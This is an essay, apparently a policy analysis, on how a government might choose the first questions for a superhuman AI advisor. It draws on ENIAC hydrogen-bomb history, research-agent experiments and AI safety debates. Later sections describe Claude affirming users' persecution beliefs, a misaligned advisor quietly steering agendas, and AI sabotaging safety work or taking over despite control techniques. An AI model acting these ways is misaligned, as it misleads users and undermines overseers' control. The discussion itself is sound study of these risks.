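The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in 1949, made the question urgent. Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a secret history, *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (Bethe, 1952). Teller recommended speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb, and the laboratory resumed it largely on the assumptions of 1946. President Truman announced his decision to go ahead on 31 January 1950.

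On that day, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett were about halfway through checking one of those assumptions. They had started a simplified ignition calculation by hand in December. Before the end of February they knew they had assumed far too little tritium. They began again with more, but the results were still poor.

Work on the problem resumed on the ENIAC in June. According to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, the early results seemed to support the physicists' hopes, but the complete results vindicated Ulam. A director who wanted the Super and could choose when to stop might have stopped the calculation at the early results. That summer Enrico Fermi and Ulam also found that pure deuterium would probably not keep burning. Bethe concluded in his memorandum that, unless a fuller calculation brought surprises, every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong.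 Teller himself later called the earlier calculations "superficial" in an interview recorded by Web of Stories.

The early answer probably helped sustain interest in the design. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe writes that one of the Super's two main problems seemed reasonably well in hand in 1949 because of calculations Teller's group had made from 1944 to 1946. The ENIAC run was the most elaborate of these. But Mark believed the main studies would have continued even without Teller, because physicists found the problem fascinating and felt a moral responsibility to find out whether the bomb was possible. The Soviet test would also have revived interest whatever the ENIAC had shown. The first answer seems to have made the Super look more promising than it was, rather than to have kept the whole programme going.

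Los Alamos could probably have discovered the mistake sooner. The first hand calculation took less than three months, and Bethe's memorandum describes Ulam working on it separately from Teller's main effort, with one assistant and one "computer", a person who did arithmetic. Checking by hand therefore required few people and little time, but almost four years passed before anyone tried. The laboratory had only eight theorists at the end of 1946. It was also expecting better machines, and Mark notes that reports from these years repeatedly use the phrase "when high-speed computing machinery becomes available". Expecting a better answer later may have discouraged people from working out a rough one by hand.

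In early 1951, Ulam and Teller devised a different kind of hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested successfully in November 1952. Bethe's *Comments* insists that concentrated work on the Super would never have led to it. His memorandum gives a slightly different account, in which the laboratory, while preparing a test of how to ignite the fuel, happened to choose a method that also compressed it. Studying this method led Teller to think about fuel at high density. Bethe also credits Teller's persistent belief in the hydrogen bomb when the calculations would have led nearly every other scientist to give up. If the mistaken optimism of 1946 helped sustain that belief, the first question did have a lasting effect on weapons, but in a way nobody could have planned.

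### From neutrons to weather

The ENIAC's next major job for Los Alamos was also about bombs. In 1948 it ran the first computerised Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to estimate results that are too complicated to work out directly. The simulations tracked individual neutrons through an atomic bomb. Random numbers determined how far each neutron travelled before it hit something, and whether it then bounced off, was absorbed, or split an atom and released more neutrons. After tracking thousands of neutrons, the physicists could estimate whether the chain reaction was growing.

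This work also changed the machine. Programmers had set up each problem with cables and switches, which could take weeks or months, according to Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos. A team converted the ENIAC to follow coded instructions held in an addressable memory instead. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, calls the Monte Carlo program the first in this modern style to run on any computer. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, did much of the programming.

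The new mode helped meteorologists two years later. George Platzman, who helped make the first computer weather forecasts, said it "greatly simplified our work", according to Smithsonian Magazine. John von Neumann had chosen weather prediction too. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) traces his interest in turbulent fluids to the mid-1930s and reports that he regarded weather prediction as the most complex problem of its kind that anyone had conceived. In 1946, months after the first hydrogen bomb run, the Navy agreed to fund a proposed meteorology project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

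The Institute's own computer was late, so the meteorologists borrowed the ENIAC for 33 days from 5 March 1950 and made four 24-hour forecasts. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, report that each took about 24 hours to compute, just keeping pace with the weather. When Lynch recreated the forecasts with modern data, three of the four did worse on one common measure of error than assuming that nothing would change. But three were substantially better than that assumption on a measure of the pressure patterns that matter most to forecasters. Computer forecasting was in regular use within about five years.

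By June, the ENIAC was running calculations for the Super again. Peaceful work on weather forecasting had not displaced its military use, and even the forecasters depended on military support. They worked under a Navy contract and used an Army machine, which the US Weather Bureau had to request for them.

### The next machines

Los Alamos completed its own computer, the MANIAC, in 1952. Its first job was work on the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Mark writes that for a period that year, the MANIAC and two other computers, the SEAC in Washington and a UNIVAC in Philadelphia, ran almost full-time on the new design. The SEAC belonged to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. According to a letter in Physics Today, *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (2015), the SEAC made the final prediction of the yield for the November test.

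But scientists almost immediately began using the MANIAC for a wider range of problems. Seidel's *From Mars to Minerva* describes how Fermi used it that same summer to analyse particle experiments. It took five minutes to solve a set of equations that had taken weeks by hand. Other scientists soon used it to study prime numbers, the genetic code and the flow of fluids. It also played a simplified form of chess, with no bishops and a 36-square board.

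The MANIAC's design came from the computer von Neumann was building at Princeton. According to the Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern*, governments and scientific institutions built 17 machines similar to the Princeton one. Two of them were at laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, but their uses included reactor safety, chemistry and forecasting deaths from radiation sickness. By the 1960s, computers were essential to particle physics. The physicist C. N. Yang thought that without one, his colleagues would probably not have discovered the omega meson, a short-lived particle, in 1961.

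### What the weapons work left behind

The best evidence for a lasting influence is financial. The Atomic Energy Commission helped pay for the Princeton computer and for computing centres at several universities. When IBM wanted to build a much faster machine in the 1950s, it went to Los Alamos. Its project manager later testified that he did not recall considering any other kind of organisation able to afford the new technology then. The US Weather Bureau later used the resulting computer, STRETCH, as did code-breakers and nuclear laboratories.

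Scientists in many fields adopted Monte Carlo simulation, a method developed for weapons work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the weapons laboratories' need to run such programs directly influenced the architecture of supercomputers. Fitzpatrick replies that the influence ran in both directions, because the available computers also limited the weapons that physicists could design.

Most of this influence, however, came from the laboratories' continued spending rather than the choice made in 1945. If the ENIAC's first problem had been about the weather, Los Alamos would still have become one of the richest customers for computers once Truman made the hydrogen bomb a priority. The first problem did give the laboratory a head start. Frankel and Metropolis joined discussions about the design of the ENIAC's successor while their calculation was helping to test the ENIAC. But von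 Neumann would probably have had a say in that design whatever the first problem was.

The range of questions therefore broadened within about five years, while the sources of funding changed more slowly. The broadening is roughly what one would expect if progress in one field spills over into others, since a machine that can simulate the blast inside a bomb can, with a new program, also simulate a storm. This gives some reassurance that a superhuman AI advisor that starts with submarines could soon work on tuberculosis too, but less reassurance about who would decide when it did.

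A single case can't settle the matter, and the ENIAC differs from an AI advisor in several ways. It was a calculator, so it could not propose questions or warn Teller that he had left out something important. Its first answer misled people partly because the machine was too small for the full problem, which should be less of an obstacle for a superhuman advisor.

The pace was also slow enough for other people to catch up. More than six years passed between the ENIAC's first run and the completion of the MANIAC, and Ulam could still check the machine's work by hand. The Army declassified the ENIAC in 1946, and Harlow and Metropolis recall that projects to build computers then began across the United States and in Europe. Von Neumann's group at Princeton issued reports that taught others how to program these computers. If AI companies kept their best advisors to themselves and improved them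 every few months, outsiders would lack the designs and the time that allowed meteorologists to ask their own questions.

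## Whether the advisor would correct a bad choice of questions

A superhuman AI advisor could warn its users that they had overlooked something, whereas the ENIAC could not warn Teller that he had left out an important source of energy loss. If the imaginary board asked for a plan to disable a rival's submarines, the advisor might supply it and add that a treaty would be cheaper, or that tuberculosis was likely to kill more people than the fleet. This is the best reason to doubt that the first questions matter much, because if the advisor told the board what it should have asked, the country would lose little more than the month spent answering a bad first question.

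To correct a bad choice of questions, the advisor has to notice the better question, raise it unprompted, and get someone to act on it. Even if it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, it will succeed at all three only about half the time.

### Asking what to ask

The board could make the advisor's job easier by first asking, "What should we ask?" The answer might take an afternoon instead of a month, and it could include a question the board had never considered.

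But "should" depends on what the board wants. An advisor can estimate how many people tuberculosis will kill and how likely the rival is to attack. Someone still has to decide how many deaths from disease the country would accept for a slightly lower risk of war. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues, about the company's own models, that intelligence alone doesn't settle trade-offs between values.

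The board would therefore have to add an aim to its question. "What should we ask to save the most lives?" would probably lead to questions about tuberculosis, and "What should we ask to keep the country secure?" to questions about submarines. A director who already prefers one of these topics can get it by choosing the wording, and then tell the cabinet that the advisor picked it.

The board would also find it hard to check the advisor's answer. A computer can verify a proof, but if the board asks about tuberculosis first, it will never learn how the year would have gone had it started with submarines. A cautious board might start with questions whose answers it can check and ask for priorities only after the advisor has done well on those, but until then it would be choosing the questions itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that trust earned this way might extend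 to questions that are harder to verify. But an advisor could be excellent at forecasting and still have strange priorities.

### Agents that choose their own research questions

An experiment with research agents gives some direct evidence on whether AI notices good questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex 12 hours per run to choose a question, do the research on a laptop and write a paper. A second AI model criticised Codex's five best ideas, and a third reviewed the draft. No person gave any advice about the research. Fujimura reported all five runs, not just the best.

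People had still decided a good deal in advance. One or two sentences pointed the agents towards societal problems they could study with open data. The instructions also required the agent to list at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, look for fields outside computer science where each one removed an obstacle, and write at least 12 questions. The agent then had to check, among other things, whether someone had already done the work and what decision the answer would change.

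The five runs produced 77 candidate questions in nine fields. Three fields (the environment, disasters and water, and food and agriculture) accounted for 43, and health for seven. The questions the agents finally chose were much more alike. Four of the five used satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite data about each place, and the last two used the same American inventory of wetlands. The agents in each run could not see what the other runs had done.

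The procedure explains part of this. It required a new technology whose output was public, and public records to check the results against. Few subjects have both. In one run, the second-highest-scoring idea was to test whether software that separates sounds would preserve faint bird calls. The agent dropped the idea because it couldn't access the software.

A government's advisor might also favor questions it can answer with the data it has. If the navy shares its intelligence and the clinics keep paper records, the advisor could find many good questions about submarines and few about tuberculosis. Whoever decides which data it sees would then influence which better questions it notices.

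Fujimura also describes 13 earlier runs from the system's development. These suggest that the agents' choices depended heavily on a few words from a person, as in the following examples.

| What the instructions said about the area | What the agent proposed | What it chose to study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 ideas, both mathematical | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, with "problems of the AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 ideas about AI or tools for AI agents | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
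| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 ideas about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for human researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 ideas about computer systems | Document retrieval |
| Societal problems, using open data | 14 of 15 ideas about societal problems | Measurements of long-lasting chemicals in drinking water |

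The last two rows used the same AI model. Fujimura warns that these were not controlled comparisons, because other parts of the instructions also changed, and in some cases so did the model. In another of the computer science runs, nearly half the ideas concerned compression, storage or caching. The agent seemed to take its topics from the limits on its own computer. When the instructions named no area, the agent used only about 12 minutes of the three hours it had.

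These results give some reason to doubt that the advisor would correct the board. The model that later chose drinking water had spent its previous runs on document retrieval and caches because someone had told it to work on computer science. An advisor that behaved the same way would improve the board's question about submarines without considering whether submarines were the right subject.

Asking a second AI model for criticism didn't help with this either. The critic made between 21 and 26 points in each run, and the agents accepted most of them. In every run, its comments changed how the agent measured or compared things, but never which question it chose. This was partly because the rules didn't allow the agent to adopt or reject an idea based on the critic's rankings or suggested topics. A board that asks a second advisor to comment only on its existing plans would probably get a similar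 result.

Two other AI models, acting as outside reviewers, gave the chosen questions average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the agent's study design. Fujimura considers the system weakest at choosing questions that matter. A superhuman advisor should do better, and the agents were looking for publishable papers, not national priorities. But greater ability may do less to fix the tendency to stay inside the assigned area, because an agent that stays there is following its instructions.

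### Serving, questioning or refusing a request

Even if the advisor notices that a treaty is worth asking about, whether it tells the board depends largely on the character its developer gave it. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that some superintelligent advisors might help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, while others would advise only on goals that benefit society. Advisors might also differ in whether they confirm what a user already believes or are disagreeable and encourage the user to reconsider. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the model specifications developers write now could set norms that carry over to much more capable advisors.

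OpenAI publishes its specification, the Model Spec, and explains much of the reasoning behind it. Under its "chain of command", a small set of hard rules comes first. These rules deal mainly with catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegal acts, and neither users nor the developers who build products on the models can override them. Instructions from those developers and users come next, followed by defaults for cases where nobody has stated a preference. A model should refuse requests that break a hard rule and should normally carry out the rest.

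In March 2026, OpenAI illustrated this with a user who wants help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the specification if it starts by listing ethical questions for the user to consider. A health minister might think those were the right questions. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

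The revision of 29 October 2026 puts more emphasis on judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The new version's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

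*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), contains the passage most relevant to the board. In it, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people when they most need it, in cases they did not fully anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says a model can, when appropriate, point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. One of OpenAI's examples is an angry email that the sender might regret.

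Under this guidance, the advisor could mention a treaty when it delivered the submarine plan, but it should not withhold the plan or quietly write a different one. OpenAI's phrase "when appropriate" leaves much to the advisor's judgement, though, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case because the sender will probably agree with the warning by the next morning, whereas a defence minister may never agree that tuberculosis should have come before submarines. The minister wants to deal with the submarines, so a treaty seems relevant, but a paragraph about tuberculosis would look like a change of subject.

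It also matters whose intent the advisor follows. The board types the questions, so the advisor would naturally raise its doubts with the board, even though the cabinet may need to hear them more. In the earlier example of a board that stops at a convenient moment, the cabinet could threaten to punish the board for stopping early, but only if it could tell that the board had done so. The advisor could make this visible by ending every report with a list of questions still worth asking, provided the cabinet saw the list. A board that wanted to keep its influence could tell the advisor to leave the list out. OpenAI's rules would probably allow this, since users can explicitly override many of the defaults.

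A model also may not behave the way its specification says it should. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the October revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI had explained in March that training can lag behind revisions or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and that it can't cover every situation. A government's first big decision with a superhuman advisor would probably be unlike anything in the advisor's training.

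According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue, while OpenAI's specification relies more on principles and rules of action. It is hard to say which approach would produce an advisor more willing to bring up tuberculosis.

### Advice that nobody wants to hear

An advisor's correction only helps if decision-makers listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that they might follow only the advice they find intuitively appealing, even when the rest is correct. They note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisors for their loyalty, shared ideology or personal acquaintance. Officials who choose human advisors for their loyalty may well want a loyal AI too.

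An AI advisor could also repeat leaders' assumptions back to them without obvious flattery. A president who asks for the best way to deter an attack has assumed that a rival is planning one. The president may then mistake a brilliant answer based on the same assumption for independent confirmation.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, argued that AI could instead break up groupthink in a crisis by challenging leaders' assumptions, attacking their preferred plan and checking whether they have considered all the main alternatives. It also warned that AI might make groupthink worse. The outcome would depend partly on whether leaders asked AI to challenge them, and those who most need it may be the least likely to ask.

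The data on ordinary users are much better than the data on presidents. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude on whether they could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

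In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories that they were being persecuted. In others, people handed decisions over to Claude. They repeatedly asked "what should I say", sometimes over 100 exchanges, and apparently sent the romantic messages Claude wrote with little or no change. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and felt that the words had not been their own.

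The users' ratings are more worrying than the rates. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for these harms. Developers train models on people's preferences, which could gradually teach an advisor not to say unwelcome things. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that people in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models, but these ratings count against that, at least in the short term. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe potential for harm also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, though the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

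Unlike a person asking for help with a romance, a cabinet has staff, and opponents who will attack a weak plan. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did next. It gives no reason to think that most people who consult AI lose their judgement, but it suggests that people often enjoy help that leaves their mistakes uncorrected.

In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Few people who believe a conspiracy theory want to hear that it is false, so an advisor willing to disagree with a minister might fairly often change the minister's mind. The main obstacle may be getting a developer to build such an advisor and a government to choose it.

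### Handing the agenda to the advisor

An advisor that notices better questions, always mentions them, and nearly always persuades the board has most of the agenda-setting power, even though the board is formally the director. In the earlier example with three ministers and three projects, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the winner. An advisor that recommends the order could do the same. A slight preference for questions with good data could be enough, even if the advisor never lied and had no hostile aims.

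Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can influence a choice before anyone decides. When an institution uses AI to rank or score people, the system helps define what the decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost and merit as a score. Some possibilities then look realistic and responsible, while others go unnoticed. People may have plenty of options but have had little say in what they were.

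Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, irreversible decisions that people make knowing what they are giving up. She contrasted this with drifting, in which people enter a new future through inertia or circumstance. The "illusion of opting" arises when AI gives people what looks like a meaningful choice but leaves them less able to understand it, question it or change its terms. For example, a cabinet could still be drifting when it votes freely on four questions that the advisor suggested.

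Ji makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often the problem occurs. Many of the examples concern individuals, such as a student who chooses computer science because AI makes it look like a good career, while AI is also changing the jobs the degree leads to. The argument probably applies less to a cabinet that has run health and defence policy for years and has its own ideas about both than to unfamiliar subjects, where ministers might have no list of their own to compare with the advisor's.

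Giving a person the final decision doesn't remove the problem. Ji cites research showing that people with formal authority can rely too heavily on a computer's recommendations. A South Korean journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or just endorsing a machine's conclusion. She replied that there was no simple way to monitor this, and that powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account (Bryson 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She also thinks leaders should say where their knowledge comes from, and gives the example of a slide that showed an AI-generated image with its prompt and the name of the system that made it.

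A board could do something similar by publishing the questions that the advisor proposed and rejected. Fujimura's agents kept such a record. It shows that the agent dropped the question about bird calls because it couldn't get the software, a reason unrelated to the question's importance. Without the record, an outsider would see only another paper about wetlands.

A popular advisor could also narrow the agendas of many governments at once. All five of Fujimura's runs listed the same satellite embeddings as a promising technology, although no run could see the others. If 20 cabinets consulted copies of one advisor about which questions to ask, they might get very similar lists, and all of them could miss the same question. Human boards miss questions too, but 20 separate boards are less likely to miss the same ones.

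OpenAI's rule that a model may raise considerations but not decide for the user is meant to let people get the model's corrections while still setting the agenda themselves. It seems a sensible compromise, but it works only if the advisor is aligned and people can still turn down a persuasive suggestion. If the advisor is misaligned, "What should we ask?" would be one of the worst first questions, because the board would be letting the system decide what people investigated. The advisor might recommend starting with tuberculosis and answer that question correctly, while the safety institute's question about how to make AI do what people intend stayed at the bottom of the list.

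## The case for each first priority

If the board doesn't let the advisor set the agenda, it has to weigh the four requests itself. Three of the institutions would each argue that the other projects will fail unless theirs comes first. The safety institute would say that the answers will be untrustworthy, the defence ministry that a rival will take over, and the trade ministry that the money will run out. The health ministry would argue more simply that people are dying of diseases the advisor might help to end. Real people hold versions of all four positions, and some hold several at once.

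### Alignment and defence

A misaligned advisor could spoil its answer on any subject, so the safety institute wants its own question answered first. Cotra's plan for crunch time applies the same reasoning to most of the work AI does. She described it in an October 2025 interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, while advising the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. She expects AI companies, by default, to use nearly all of their AI systems' labour to build better AI and more chips. She wants them to redirect much of it to protecting people.

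Alignment comes first on her list, both for the AI systems doing the work and for the later ones they help build. AI could also find and patch flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use AI to find them. In biodefence, it could help people detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. It could also improve collective decisions, for instance by searching for policies that people on both sides would accept, or for an agreement between the United States and China.

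Cotra compares this to the police having cars. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but they also made it easier to catch the shooters. She expects society to have far less time to adjust to AI than it had for cars, perhaps a year by default, and would much rather have ten or twenty. The plan is compatible with slowing down. A company can put anywhere from none to almost all of its AI labour into building better AI, and Cotra thinks people should use the time they gain by slowing down to do the protective work.

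The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet beyond control. People have to notice that it is coming, and it has to last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in a few weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

A company's speed-up may be difficult to notice. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks before reporting the company's speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

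AI also has to develop useful skills before it becomes dangerous. It might be brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, objected that such a narrow system would not be very dangerous. She replied that, after months of being no help with anything else, it might still find a training method that quickly produced a general and dangerous AI.

Companies find it easiest to train AI on tasks with quick, clear results, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't. Cotra worries that AI will lag in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. AI may do better at alignment research, since much of it resembles the programming and experiments that AI already does well. She would use AI that is good at AI research to develop the missing skills, and would have people start now on slow physical work such as stockpiling protective equipment.

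### Three ways the plan could fail

The AI helpers might be misaligned, and Wiblin suggested that alignment was the worst job to give a misaligned AI. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would have just as much reason to sabotage biodefence. A company that checked all of the AI's work would move slowly, and one that stopped checking would give the AI the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which get useful work from an AI without trusting it, will be good enough for the early systems.

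The AI helpers might also be useless outside AI research, a possibility Wiblin and Cotra discussed. But Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that companies never redirect much of their AI labour. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people, under pressure from rivals, might put 100 of them on safety. That could be more than its human safety staff but still far too few to keep up with events.

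If one company slows down out of caution, the others can keep going. In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. Wiblin proposed that companies could sign a contract to spend half their computing power on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra thought antitrust law would probably be an obstacle. A legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to tell which teams were really doing safety research.

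### Has any company promised a share?

Wiblin's summary of the interview says that no company had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour. That still seems true in early December 2026, though companies now publish more about what they do.

OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team doing this work, who said OpenAI never kept the promise. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team disbanded less than a year after the pledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20%, but The Decoder describes it as covering safety measures in general. A company could meet much of such a pledge by monitoring its models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring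 adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, but monitoring is part of running current models, not research on how to align the next one.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI used about 12%. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. This is a prediction about its own conduct, which is weaker than a promise.

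The 6% figure also depends on what counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. A company that used their rule might well report a smaller safety share.

On 19 November, LessWrong user ptd (2026) was still asking for a first commitment. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd wants companies to promise a quarter of their computing power to safety once models reach 205 on an index of capability, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the quarter on nuclear plants, which often put 20% to 30% of their capital costs into safety, but considers it obviously too little.

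Outsiders could pay for some of the work instead. Cotra discussed whether a foundation should keep billions of dollars ready to buy AI labour at crunch time, much as it now pays researchers' salaries. The leading company might refuse to sell access to its best model, or charge a great deal because it could use the same chips to train the next one. A foundation could protect itself against high prices by owning chips, or shares in companies that make them. It would also have to decide quickly. Cotra said grants at her organisation went through two to four layers of approval, a process that would be slow if a foundation had to spend a billion dollars in six months.

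### Why a few months could matter

People who want protective AI can work towards it without waiting for a company's promise. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up particular applications, such as forecasting, treaty verification and automated alignment research. They doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, since companies will eventually build most useful things. But the market takes time to produce them, and speeding one up by a few months may be enough to change which of two abilities arrives first.

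Suppose AI will become able to design a dangerous virus in March and to run a good system for detecting new viruses in June. Bringing the detection system forward by two months would cut the period of danger from three months to one, and four months would eliminate it, even though both abilities would have arrived by summer anyway.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting specialised data, building ways to grade an AI's performance, and removing obstacles to adoption, so that a tool works as soon as the underlying model is good enough. A small group can do much of this alone, but delaying a dangerous application usually requires others to agree. They also want to persuade company leaders and governments to give these tools computing power early, which is an attempt to influence the director. They thought about 30% of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's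 survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on this work.

Some tools proposed as defensive could also do harm. AI that helps groups coordinate could help a small clique take power and keep it. AI that can enforce a treaty could also hold people to terms they agreed to before they understood them. "Defensive" describes what someone hopes to do with a tool, so a board that accepted every request with that label would still have to ask who would use the answer.

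### Is a year of AI safety research enough?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that AI companies are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, asking the alignment question first would be right but far from enough.

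*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how much extra safety work might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, a company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. After 18 months it has an AI that outperforms the top human experts, and there is a 75% chance that people have lost control by then. Gan stresses that the 75% figure is a judgement built into the scenario, not an estimate. Gan then models the company moving computing power from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, because early safety knowledge reduces every later danger. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the company starts with a lower risk of 25%, the chance falls to 14%.

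On these numbers, the extra safety work achieves an extraordinary amount for the effort it takes, but hardly anyone would accept the risk that remains. Cotra therefore has good reason to redirect labour, and Lifland has good reason to want more time as well. They disagree less than it might seem, since Cotra also says that 12 months would not be enough and that she hopes for a slowdown when crunch time begins.

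### Military advantage

The defence ministry's case is that a rival with overwhelming military power could decide what everyone else was allowed to do, including how they used their own AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that was supposed to get the 20%, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He used the 1991 Gulf War as a guide. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. If AI compresses decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could have the same effect. Aschenbrenner thought that even nuclear deterrence might fail, because better sensors could find the submarines a country relies on to strike back.

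He also replied to the safety institute that a country with a comfortable lead can spend some of it on alignment, but one that is only weeks ahead has no time to spare. On this view, a country gets the chance to be careful by pursuing the lead.

American officials have made the first half of the argument more often than the second. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and benefit economically and militarily. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, which is almost the opposite of the safety institute's position.

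Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the military case without drawing Hegseth's conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that democracies should slow down enough to develop it safely. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that agreed not to compete.

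The main objection is that rivals will try to stop this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country making an open bid for dominance would endanger everyone, including its rival, if it lost control of its AI, and would have the rival in its power if it kept control. The rival therefore has a reason to sabotage the project either way, first by spying and hacking, and eventually perhaps by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter any such bid.

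A defender of the military case can reply that sabotage might not work. A rival has to know that a project is close to success, and it may not be able to damage computers that are underground or spread over many sites. But a rival that doubts it could succeed later has a reason to act sooner. If a spy reports that the board's first question is how to disable the rival's submarines, the rival learns that the country has a superhuman advisor and wants its help to disable them, while a question about tuberculosis would reveal only that the advisor exists.

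Aschenbrenner's argument also supports having the best AI more than it supports asking it about weapons. A country with a two-year lead could use it to work on alignment and health, then start on weapons if its rival began to catch up. This would fail only if the rival could close the gap faster than the country could turn the AI's answers into defences. Building factories and training crews takes years, so the defence ministry would have a reason to start some work early, particularly on defences that don't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate.

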